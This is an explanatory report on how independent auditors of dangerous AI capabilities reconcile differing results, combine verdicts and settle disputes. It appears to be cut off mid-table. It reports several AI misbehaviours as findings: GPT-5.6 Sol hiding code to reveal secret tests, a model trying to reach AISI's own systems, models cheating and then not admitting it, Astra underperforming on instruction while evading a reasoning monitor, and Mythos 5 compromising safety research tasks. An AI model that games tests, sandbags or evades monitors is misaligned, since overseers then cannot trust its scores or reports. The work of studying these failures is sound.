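Testing laboratories use "repeatability" to mean how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same staff, method and equipment, and "reproducibility" to mean how closely they agree when different laboratories do the test. An auditor that runs a harness ten times measures repeatability, and the margin of error in its report usually covers only that.

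To decide whether two laboratories disagree, metrologists often use the normalised error:

|*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two results and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their 95% margins. A value above 1 indicates a real discrepancy, although chance alone will produce such a value in about 1 in 20 comparisons. If one auditor reports a success rate of 35 ± 10% and another 60 ± 12%, the gap is 25 points and the combined margin is √(100 + 144), or 15.6 points. The normalised error is therefore 1.6, so the auditors should look for a cause. To get margins this narrow, the first auditor would need roughly 87 independent attempts and the second roughly 64. For the two Mythos Preview results, with ten attempts each, the normalised error is only about 0.7.

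The formula works only if the auditors state their margins honestly and in the same way. In the 2024 pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American institute reported 82.7 ± 0.3% on reading comprehension and the British one 73.3 ± 0.4%. If those are 95% margins, the normalised error is about 19. If they are standard errors, which are about half as wide, it is about 9. Either way, each institute's margin covered its own repeatability but not the effect of its prompts. On the mathematics test, the two still reported 96.4 ± 0.5% and 94.8 ± 0.6% after debugging. The normalised error there is about 2 if those are 95% margins and about 1 if they are standard errors, so the auditors can't tell whether they disagree until they know which kind of margin was reported.

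An auditor can also avoid discrepancies by claiming a very wide margin of error, since 35 ± 40% is consistent with almost any result. The formula assumes that the two auditors' errors are independent. When auditors use the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects both results in similar ways, so the combined margin is too wide and can hide a real difference. These auditors should compare their results task by task instead.

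### What a proficiency test would circulate

Proficiency testing helps laboratories find many of these problems before they matter. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing its reference value. The organiser then compares each result with that value and tells the laboratories which results were too far off.

AI evaluation has no publicly known scheme of this kind in regular use. The institutes' pilot came close. Three teams tested the same open model and found out why their results differed, but they had no reference value. CAISI did something similar on its own before it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, in April 2026. It reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, to rule out errors in how it was running the model.

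A full AI version could send each auditor four things:

| Item | What the auditor returns | Weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An open model with fixed weights and settings, and a set of short questions | A score and its margin | Wrong configuration, or software that misreads answers |
| The same model and a set of agent tasks | Success rates at several budgets | A poor harness or a broken tool |
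| A model with a known ability that appears only under certain conditions | Whether the auditor found the ability, and how | Weak elicitation |
| Transcripts that contain known cheating, refusals and tool faults | A label for each transcript | Careless review |

The organiser could use the participants' average as the reference value for the first two items, but every participant might underestimate the model in the same way. For the hidden ability and the marked transcripts, the organiser knows the right answer beforehand. AISI staff used the same approach in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, where they estimated how much an automated monitor missed by testing it on cheating they had identified by hand.

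A good result on a proficiency test would show that the auditor can do the work, though probably under favourable conditions. A team that knows it is being tested may assign its best engineers and spend three weeks on the test, then have four days to evaluate the next commercial model.

### The order of checks

If the normalised error is above 1, the auditors should compare their results task by task. A gap that comes from only two or three tasks suggests faulty environments, leaked answers or a scoring rule that affects only those tasks. A gap of similar size on every task suggests a difference in the model, its safeguards, the harness or the budget.

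The steps below start with facts that take minutes to check and could make the rest of the comparison pointless, and end with questions of judgement.

| Check | What to compare in the logs | Re-run that would show the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint, host, context length and reasoning setting | The same 50 short questions through both connections |
| Active safeguards | Filter settings and blocked requests | Blocked tasks with the filters off |
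| Refusals | Share of runs that ended in a refusal, by task | Refused tasks several more times, or on a version trained not to refuse |
| Harness | Prompts, tool errors and cut-off outputs | Each team with the other team's harness |
| Budget | Tokens used, and how each failed run ended | Runs that hit the limit, with a higher limit |
| Task faults | Missing files, crashes and failed downloads | An expert's known solution in both environments |
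| Contamination | Web searches, and answers that appear before any work | New tasks of similar difficulty |
| Deliberate underperformance | Reasoning about being tested or about what a high score would lead to | The same tasks with a different stated consequence, or after further training |
| Scoring | Raw outcomes, cheating labels and excluded runs | Both teams score the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels |
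| Human baseline | Who was timed, and which times are estimates | The same model runs with the other team's times |
| Threshold judgement | Each team's written reasons | Each team judges the other's data |

The auditors should apply every check to both results. If they search only the result that looks odd and stop at the first fault that brings it into line, they may miss the same fault in the other result or change a result that was right. When certifying that a model lacks an ability, they should treat the lower score with at least as much suspicion as the higher one. They should keep the original scores in the report so that readers can see what changed and why.

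### Different models under the same name

AISI's results for Mythos Preview show why auditors should compare model versions first. AISI tested two checkpoints with the same product name, and commented that later iterations of a model can change estimates of frontier capabilities without a new release. If two auditors had each tested a different checkpoint, they might have spent days comparing harnesses without realizing that the models differed.

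Two auditors can also test a model with different safeguards without knowing it. OpenAI says that some outside cyber tests of its models use custom configurations with weaker safeguards, to measure the underlying capability. Safeguards may also change between the test and the release. AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. An auditor who tested the later version could have reached a different conclusion even if neither team made a mistake.

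Refusals can affect results even with open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow cyber tasks, mainly those on reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled code). In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the testers got round the refusals by retrying those tasks a few times. A team that counted each first refusal as a failure would have reported a less capable model.

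### Exchanging harnesses and budgets

The joint exercises and AISI's range tests showed that harness and budget can have large effects, and auditors can often find these effects in records they already have. When Seah and colleagues removed an agent's Python tool, success rates on the easier set of cyber tasks changed little, but one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times. Auditors who saw a jump like that in one team's logs could suspect a missing or broken tool before re-running any tasks.

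The best way to test whether the harness causes the gap is for the two teams to swap harnesses. If team A's score rises from 35% to 58% with B's harness, and team B's falls from 60% to 37% with A's, the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. If each team's score stays about the same with either harness, the cause is probably the hosting, the tasks or the scoring. A dozen tasks may be enough to detect a difference this large, provided each team runs them several times.

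How a run ended is often more informative about the token budget than the number of tokens it used. In the third joint exercise, one model usually continued on failed tasks until it ran out of tokens, while the other stopped on its own long before the limit. A higher limit might help a model that was still making progress when it ran out, but it will do little for one that stopped early. In that case, a better prompt or an instruction to continue may be more useful.

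Evaluators also measure token budgets in different units. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and token budget. It allows 500,000 "weighted" tokens for each task. Another auditor can't compare this budget with an ordinary token limit without knowing how CAISI weights the tokens.

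### Faults in the tasks or in the model's effort

A fault in a task may show up as something other than a failed attempt. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that it was impossible to solve. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. An auditor with a working copy of the task might have recorded an ordinary success or failure, while AISI's logs showed a cheating attempt. It therefore makes sense for auditors to check the tasks before arguing about a model's behaviour.

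Contamination is harder to distinguish from a difference between tests. CAISI measured 74% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 79% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified, but 44% and 60% on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built. The wider gap on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek's model had seen some of the public tasks in training, but PortBench may also require skills that the model lacks, and CAISI does not claim contamination. Testing both models on new tasks written to resemble the public ones would help to separate the two explanations.

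Auditors have even less evidence if they suspect that a model held back. They can check its written reasoning, and METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and in some cases considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it. A lack of any mention of underperformance is therefore probably weak evidence that a model tried its best. Further training on similar tasks is a better test, because a large improvement after a little training suggests that the model already had the ability, whatever its reason for not using it.

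### How to count a run in which the model cheated

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest published example of a scoring rule changing the result. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR usually gives the model six attempts at each task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious attempts, then several human reviewers check them and decide how to score them.

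GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some runs it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
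|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

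In an invented example, a model solves a long task honestly twice, cheats three times and fails once. Its success rate is 33% if the auditor counts cheating as failure, 67% if they discard the cheating runs and 83% if they count cheating as success. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill. Discarding the runs left METR without data for several long tasks, which are the ones that determine a long time horizon.

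In the GPT-5.4 evaluation that OpenAI describes, cheating only roughly doubled the estimate, from about 6 hours to about 13. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. One auditor could have published the highest figure and another the lowest from the same transcripts, and a reader would have thought they disagreed about the model's ability.

Even if auditors agree on a rule beforehand, they still have to find the cheating. When AISI questioned models after they had tried to cheat, their answers did not reliably acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected them. It treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

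The most useful re-run gives the model the same task with the loophole closed. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. Two teams that use different instructions may therefore find different amounts of cheating, even if they define and detect it in the same way.

### Human baselines and the threshold

Results expressed in human time depend on the people who were timed as well as on the model. If one auditor's experts took twice as long on every task as another's, the first auditor would report a time horizon twice as long from the same model runs.

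METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of 4 and 16 hours is 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 10. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does that work every day. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and it has few measured times for those, so its longest estimates are the least certain.

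The auditors can check, without running the model again, whether their results differ because they used different figures for how long the tasks take people. Each recalculates its result using the other's times for the tasks they share. If the gap closes, the different times explain it, and the auditors agree about the model's performance.

Two auditors who agree on every number may still reach different conclusions about a threshold. METR had no robust time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, but concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. A more cautious auditor could accept all of that evidence and still refuse to sign, because the one test designed for the purpose had not produced a usable result. Running the same test again would not resolve that disagreement.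 Both auditors should write down how they reached their conclusions from the evidence, so that the client can see where their reasoning differed.

### Why there are so few published disagreements

It is hard to find a published case in which two outside evaluators tested the same version of a model for the same dangerous capability and got different results. The nearest recent example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, but most of the difference between the evaluators' results disappears on closer inspection.

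| | CAISI, May 2026 | AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance behind leading models | About 8 months | About 5 months on narrow cyber tasks, and more than 7 on the range |
| What they tested | Nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | 70 narrow cyber tasks and a small set of cyber ranges |
| How they calculated the distance | One combined score for each model, compared over time | The most similar earlier model on each kind of test |
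| Token limit for the cyber tests | 1 million weighted tokens | 2.5 million per narrow task, 100 million on the range |

CAISI and AISI mostly measured different things, although their headline figures could look like two governments disagreeing about a Chinese model. CAISI's eight-month figure covers five subjects, while AISI's five-month figure covers short cyber tasks. AISI's own two figures differ by more than two months because the model did worse on the long cyber range than on the short tasks. On CAISI's single cyber benchmark, V4 Pro scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, but CAISI estimated the 32% from only part of the test.

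The two institutes later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a single set of results, with one success in ten attempts at "The Last Ones". It doesn't report whether the institutes' separate measurements ever differed. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

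Evaluators have little time to repeat each other's work. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the evaluation group Palisade Research, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A time-horizon evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. In May 2026, for example, it had no published time horizon for GPT-5.5, whose cyber abilities AISI had tested.

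Confidentiality probably also hides some disagreements. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Two auditors under separate agreements like this might not be allowed to compare logs.

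Before a certification starts, the client's contracts should allow the auditors to share transcripts, settings and task-level results with each other. The budget should also set aside some runs for finding the cause of a discrepancy. Otherwise, if their results differ, the auditors may have no way to find out why.

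## Turning several results into one verdict

Auditors' results may still differ after they have traced every difference to its cause, but the client needs one answer on whether the model has reached the threshold. AI auditing appears to have no agreed rule for combining several reports into one answer, and today the developer usually decides.

### Why an average can hide a dangerous ability

Suppose three auditors test Model X on the same simulated network, each with the harness it considers strongest, and the model succeeds in 0%, 10% and 80% of attempts. The average is 30%, but an attacker who used the best harness would succeed 80% of the time. A capability threshold concerns the most a skilled user can get a model to do, so the results from the two weaker harnesses are no reason to lower the estimate. Averages are still useful when auditors run the same tasks with the same harness, because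 they are then all estimating the same number.

Taking the highest score can also mislead, because that score is often partly luck. If three auditors measure the same success rate and each has a typical error of 10 points, the highest of their scores will be about 8.5 points too high on average. The client should ask for new attempts using the method that scored highest and rely on those results.

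A success may also be invalid. METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a result can depend on how cheating is treated, and contamination raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra received the details of a known software flaw, failed to exploit it, and then took control of the program through a different flaw that it recalled. OpenAI believes such recall may have inflated the model's score.

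OpenAI handled another doubtful success well. Its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser, and it had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Unlike the first attack, the adapted one is good evidence that Astra can break into hardened software, meaning software with strong protections against attack. Another team's failure to repeat it would not cancel that evidence.

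### Three auditors and four decision rules

In this invented example, three independent auditors each report whether a model is dangerous, meaning that it has reached a threshold. Each auditor raises an alarm for 70% of dangerous models and 10% of other models. Before the tests, the client thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
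|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm counts | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.9% |
| Majority decides | 21.6% | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| All three must raise the alarm | 65.7% | 0.1% | 14.1% |
| Any alarm leads to a check, which decides | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

If any alarm counts, a dangerous model passes only when all three auditors miss it (0.3³ = 0.027), but a safe model fails when even one auditor wrongly flags it (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Under majority rule, a dangerous model passes when at most one auditor detects it (0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.216). The last column combines these rates with the 20% starting chance that a model is dangerous to give the chance that a model that passes is dangerous. For the any-alarm rule, this is 0.2 × 0.027 / (0.2 × 0.027 + 0.8 × 0.729) ≈ 0.009.

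The any-alarm rule misses the fewest dangerous models, but 53% of the models it flags are below the threshold. In the last row, reviewers check each alarm by reading the transcripts and repeating the successful runs. This reduces the share to 19%, assuming they uphold the alarm for 95% of dangerous models and dismiss it for 80% of the others.

The best rule depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without stronger safeguards is 50 times as bad as adding them to a model that doesn't need them. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above about 2% (1/51). The chance of danger is below that level for a model cleared under the any-alarm rule, but well above it for one cleared by majority.

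The client can also work out what a particular mix of reports implies. An alarm is seven times as likely for a dangerous model as for one below the threshold (0.7/0.1), so it multiplies the odds of danger by 7. A clean report divides them by 3 (0.3/0.9). The starting odds are 1 to 4, so one alarm and two clean reports give 0.25 × 7 / 9 ≈ 0.19, a probability of about 16%, slightly below the 20% before testing. But suppose the reviewers have checked the success so thoroughly that only one in 1,000 models below the threshold could have produced it. The alarm then multiplies the odds by 700, which raises the probability to about 95% despite the two clean reports.

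### When a model defeats every auditor

These figures assume that the auditors' misses are independent, but auditors often share errors. If every auditor misses the same 10% of dangerous models and misses on the rest are independent, the any-alarm rule with three auditors misses about 12.4% of dangerous models (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027) instead of 2.7%. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous rises from 0.9% to 4.1%, which is above the 2% level at which safeguards were worth adding. Ten auditors would still miss about 10% of dangerous models and would raise false alarms for 65% of models that aren't dangerous.

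With this shared blind spot, the any-alarm rule with a check has a 4.3% chance of missing a dangerous capability, almost the same as without the check. The check removes most of the false alarms at little extra risk, so the client would gain more by spending money on the check and a different testing method than by hiring more auditors of the same kind.

Deliberate underperformance could create such a blind spot. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra did not hide its underperformance when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor. These tests also do not show that Astra underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI thinks it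 probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the finding as among the most important facts about the launch. The finding matters most for verdicts that a model is below a threshold, because these depend on low scores.

### Weights, expert panels and written arguments

A client could give more weight to auditors who have been right in the past. In the calculation above, an alarm from an auditor who detects 90% of dangerous models and raises false alarms for 5% of the others would multiply the odds by 18 instead of 7. But estimating a 70% detection rate to within 10 points would require the auditor's results on about 80 models known to be dangerous, and no AI auditor has such a record. Clients also rarely learn whether a clean verdict was correct, since a model that nobody has misused may still be dangerous. Proficiency tests with planted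 abilities could supply part of the record, but an auditor's success at finding a planted cyber ability may be a poor guide to its work in biology.

Structured expert judgement is another option when there are few data. Experts write down their estimates separately, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates, and an organiser then combines these by a rule fixed beforehand. In Cooke's classical model, the experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and those who judge their own uncertainty well get more weight. AI auditing has few suitable questions, because researchers have seldom established how test scores relate to real attacks or laboratory work. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set three of its new biology thresholds, but it calls these thresholds preliminary and says that setting them was difficult. Such a survey is useful, but the client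 can't tell from it which experts to trust when they disagree.

A written argument doesn't need a track record. Its writer states the verdict, breaks it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and answers every result that counts against the verdict. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes this form, with eight numbered claims. A separate part covers limitations, including the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

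AI auditing has no agreed standard for judging a company's answer to a contrary result, and nobody outside the company has the authority to reject a poor answer. METR found the reasoning in one of Anthropic's earlier reports inadequate, but a reviewer in that position can only publish its criticism.

The people who judge the argument also need a complete list of contrary results, because these are easy to miss in a long document. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula complains that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The result concerns the model's behaviour more than its capability, but a worrying capability score could be missed in the same way.

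For a certification with three or four auditors, the best available procedure is probably to check every alarm and then require a written argument. Each contrary result should get its own entry that explains whether it is invalid, irrelevant to the claim or outweighed by better evidence. An auditor who doesn't accept an explanation should be able to record a dissent in the certificate.

### How OpenAI decided on Astra

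Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It had reached that conclusion the previous night, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for a firmer finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, monitored all of the model's work as an agent and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

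On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer ones. On that test, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also cited the browser attack and a successful attack on a hardened operating system.

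Irregular also tested Astra. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This is the main contrary result because the threshold concerns hardened systems.

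OpenAI reported Irregular's findings in the system card but did not explain how it weighed them against its own. The different set-ups may explain why their results differed. OpenAI gave Astra internet access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work on parts of a task), while Irregular kept it off the public internet. OpenAI and Irregular may also have meant different things by "hardened".

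OpenAI was right to give its own valid successes more weight than Irregular's failures. An independent auditor might still hesitate to certify that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, because the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes successful attacks on only one hardened browser and one operating system. The auditor could certify those two attacks immediately. To certify the Critical level, it would need successful attacks on more targets, a definition of "many", or evidence that Astra had met the threshold's other condition.

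The biology verdicts depended more on how OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI compared Astra with experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge, and Astra scored above the provisional threshold on three. On one of these, Astra refused many questions and answered only 63% correctly, but OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90% and put it above the 80% threshold. SecureBio left refused questions out of its scores. Two reports could therefore give different scores for the same answers, and averaging them would make little sense.

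OpenAI cautiously assumes that the model could have answered every question it refused. In one part of the system card, OpenAI says that Astra "reaches" the High level in biology. Elsewhere it says that it is treating Astra as High as a precaution, and that laboratory studies may change this conclusion. A company can apply the same safeguards under either statement, but an auditor would have to decide which one to sign.

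To assess the Critical level in biology, OpenAI relied on four of its own biological design tests, and Astra scored below the provisional threshold on all of them. On SecureBio's test of evading biosecurity screening, a response got full marks for the first time, though SecureBio's experts were unsure whether the method would work in practice. Anyone defending the verdict in writing would have to explain whether this result bears on the Critical level and why it does not change the verdict.

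An internal safety group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient for release. Outside evaluators supplied evidence but had no vote. The Belfer Center found documented policy responses to 40 of 211 adverse findings by outside evaluators, and only one of those responses involved binding action.

### How Anthropic decided on Opus 5.5

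Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It bases its argument about CB-2 on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic had used a similar comparison to judge that Claude Opus 5's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5.

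Applying an earlier model's verdict to a very similar new model saves a lot of testing, but any doubt about that verdict carries over. In its system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". Small improvements can also add up. If a model is 10 points below a threshold and each successor scores 3 points more than the last, the fourth successor will be above the threshold, although no single step looked important. An auditor should compare each new model with the last one that had a full set of tests, and ask for another full set before the margin runs out.

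Anthropic used outside results mainly to support its finding on automated AI research. It judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and it described outside testing as consistent with that judgment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside evaluators. In the system card's executive summary, Anthropic cites no outside test for its chemical and biological findings.

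It is accurate to call METR's (2026) result "consistent" with Anthropic's, but readers can easily take the word to mean more than it does. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 working days and used five tasks to examine whether the model was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. That question is close to Anthropic's own, but METR said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. A certificate should not present such a result as independent confirmation that the model is below the threshold.

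### Reached, not reached and not ruled out

A yes-or-no verdict would force auditors to guess when the evidence is incomplete. A third verdict, "not ruled out", lets them say they can't support either answer.

| Verdict | When it applies | What the certificate should state |
|---|---|---|
| **Reached** | At least one success meets the wording of the threshold and has passed a check | The task, model version, harness, budget and success rate; who checked the success and how; why other auditors' failures do not change the verdict |
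| **Not reached** | No valid success, strong elicitation, and a margin that the auditors agreed on beforehand | The methods and budgets tried; how close the model came; the statistical limit; known blind spots; the changes that would end the finding |
| **Not ruled out** | The evidence supports neither of the other verdicts | What is missing or in conflict; which test could settle it and by what date; the safeguards that apply until then |

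Brundage and colleagues propose that every report follow a standard structure covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The certificate should also mention any pending appeal by the developer.

The auditors could certify "reached" for Model X after one confirmed network takeover, even if it took hundreds of attempts. They should report the success rate and cost so readers can tell a rare success from a routine one.

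A verdict of "not reached" requires more explanation. Suppose three auditors each made 240 runs on the same 12 networks and the model failed every time. They could report 720 failures, but the 95% upper limit on the share of similar networks that the model might take over would still be 22%, because they tested only 12 networks. The certificate should give that limit beside the number of runs. It should also avoid the phrase "no evidence of dangerous capability", because that could be equally true after four days of poor testing.

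The combined verdict on Model X should normally be "not ruled out" if an auditor's result is "no finding" and nobody else has a valid success, or if an alarm remains unresolved. In either case, the auditors should refuse to certify that the model is below the threshold. They can still sign a statement of what they tested and what remains open.

Developers already act on uncertain verdicts. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections, so it released the model with them. OpenAI replaced the "cannot rule out" verdict for Astra with a firm finding after 25 days. Without a deadline and a planned test, an uncertain verdict could last as long as the model is in use.

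Auditors may find it harder to use these verdicts if developers move away from fixed thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's evaluations, the company's 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. An auditor can check the reasoning behind such an assessment, but Anthropic would need to make a narrower claim before the auditor could certify that a model is above or below a particular level.

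## Settling disputes between auditors and with the developer

The outcome of a dispute over a dangerous-capability evaluation depends largely on the contract the parties signed before the tests. They may disagree about a result, what the results mean, or what an auditor may see and publish, and each kind of dispute needs its own procedure. For example, more testing can show whether a model really took over a network, but not whether the public should read about it.

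| Dispute | Typical question | Who decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor against auditor, on a result | Was the network takeover a valid success? | The client, because neither auditor can overrule the other |
| Auditor against developer, on a conclusion | Does the evidence show that the model is below the threshold? | Each side decides what it believes, and the developer decides on release |
| Auditor against developer, on access or publication | May the auditor read the training logs or print a transcript? | Usually the developer, within the limits of the contract |

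### Two auditors and one disputed result

Suppose auditor A reports that the invented Model X took full control of a simulated network. Auditor B replies that the success doesn't count, because a faulty tool revealed a password. If the usual technical checks don't resolve this, they could take the following steps, which adapt procedures from other fields:

1. Both auditors sign a short statement of what they agree on and what they dispute.
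2. The developer freezes the checkpoint, and the auditors preserve their transcripts and test environments.
3. Someone who worked on neither evaluation reads the disputed transcripts without knowing whose they are.
4. If the transcripts don't settle the question, the auditors design a new test together and run it.
5. If they still disagree, a third evaluator named in the original contract decides.

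The frozen checkpoint serves the same purpose as the second sample in anti-doping. Officials seal an athlete's urine in two bottles. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in bottle A, the athlete can ask for a test of bottle B and watch the laboratory open it. If the second test doesn't confirm the first, the positive finding is dropped. The second test catches mix-ups and contamination, but it's unlikely to expose a flawed method, because the same laboratory normally tests both bottles in the same way.

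Auditors can test a checkpoint as often as they like, but the developer normally keeps it and could swap it for another. To detect a swap, the auditors can record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. They have to watch the developer calculate it at both the original test and the retest. A matching hash doesn't show that the developer ran the model with the same filters, instructions and context length, and any outside websites the model used may have changed. Stored transcripts don't have these problems. They are often enough to settle a dispute about scoring, such as whether the model used the leaked password, but they can't show what the model would have done without the password.

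British food law provides a model for the third evaluator. An inspector typically divides a food sample into three parts, gives one to the business and one to the official analyst, and keeps the third. If the two sides' analysts disagree, the Government Chemist can act as referee and test the third part. This works because the Government Chemist has well-tested methods and a role defined in law.

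AI evaluation has neither. A third evaluator would use its own harness and probably get a third score. If it failed to repeat A's success, its harness might simply be weaker. It should therefore rule only on whether A's success was valid, without producing a new overall score. In biology, so few teams are qualified that the referee may already have worked with one of the auditors or with the developer.

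Psychologists have a procedure for joint re-tests called adversarial collaboration. Researchers with opposing views design an experiment together, write down what each expects, and often appoint a neutral arbiter. For Model X, the auditors could repair the tool and make 40 new attempts with A's harness. They would agree beforehand that one takeover without the password upholds A's finding.

They would also have to agree on what 40 failures mean. If the model's true success rate is 10%, the chance that all 40 attempts fail is only about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). If the rate is 2%, that chance is about 45%, and the auditors would need about 150 attempts to reduce the chance that every attempt fails to 5%. Forty attempts cost $20,000 and 150 cost $75,000 at the $500 a run assumed earlier.

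A joint design can fail in ways that are less likely in a psychology experiment. If the developer helps design the test, it may train the model on similar tasks beforehand. The auditors may also compromise on a test that neither considers strong. They could agree only on the type of task, budget and scoring, and let the arbiter choose the networks on the day of the test.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest AI precedent, in which the two companies tested each other's public models and released their findings in parallel. Parallel release makes it harder for either side to adjust its report after reading the other's. But each company used its own in-house tests rather than a joint design, so the exercise could not have settled a disputed result.

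### When an auditor rejects the developer's reasoning

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show in unusual detail how an auditor and a developer handle a disagreement. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

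The main survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. Five people at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

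| Issue | METR's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
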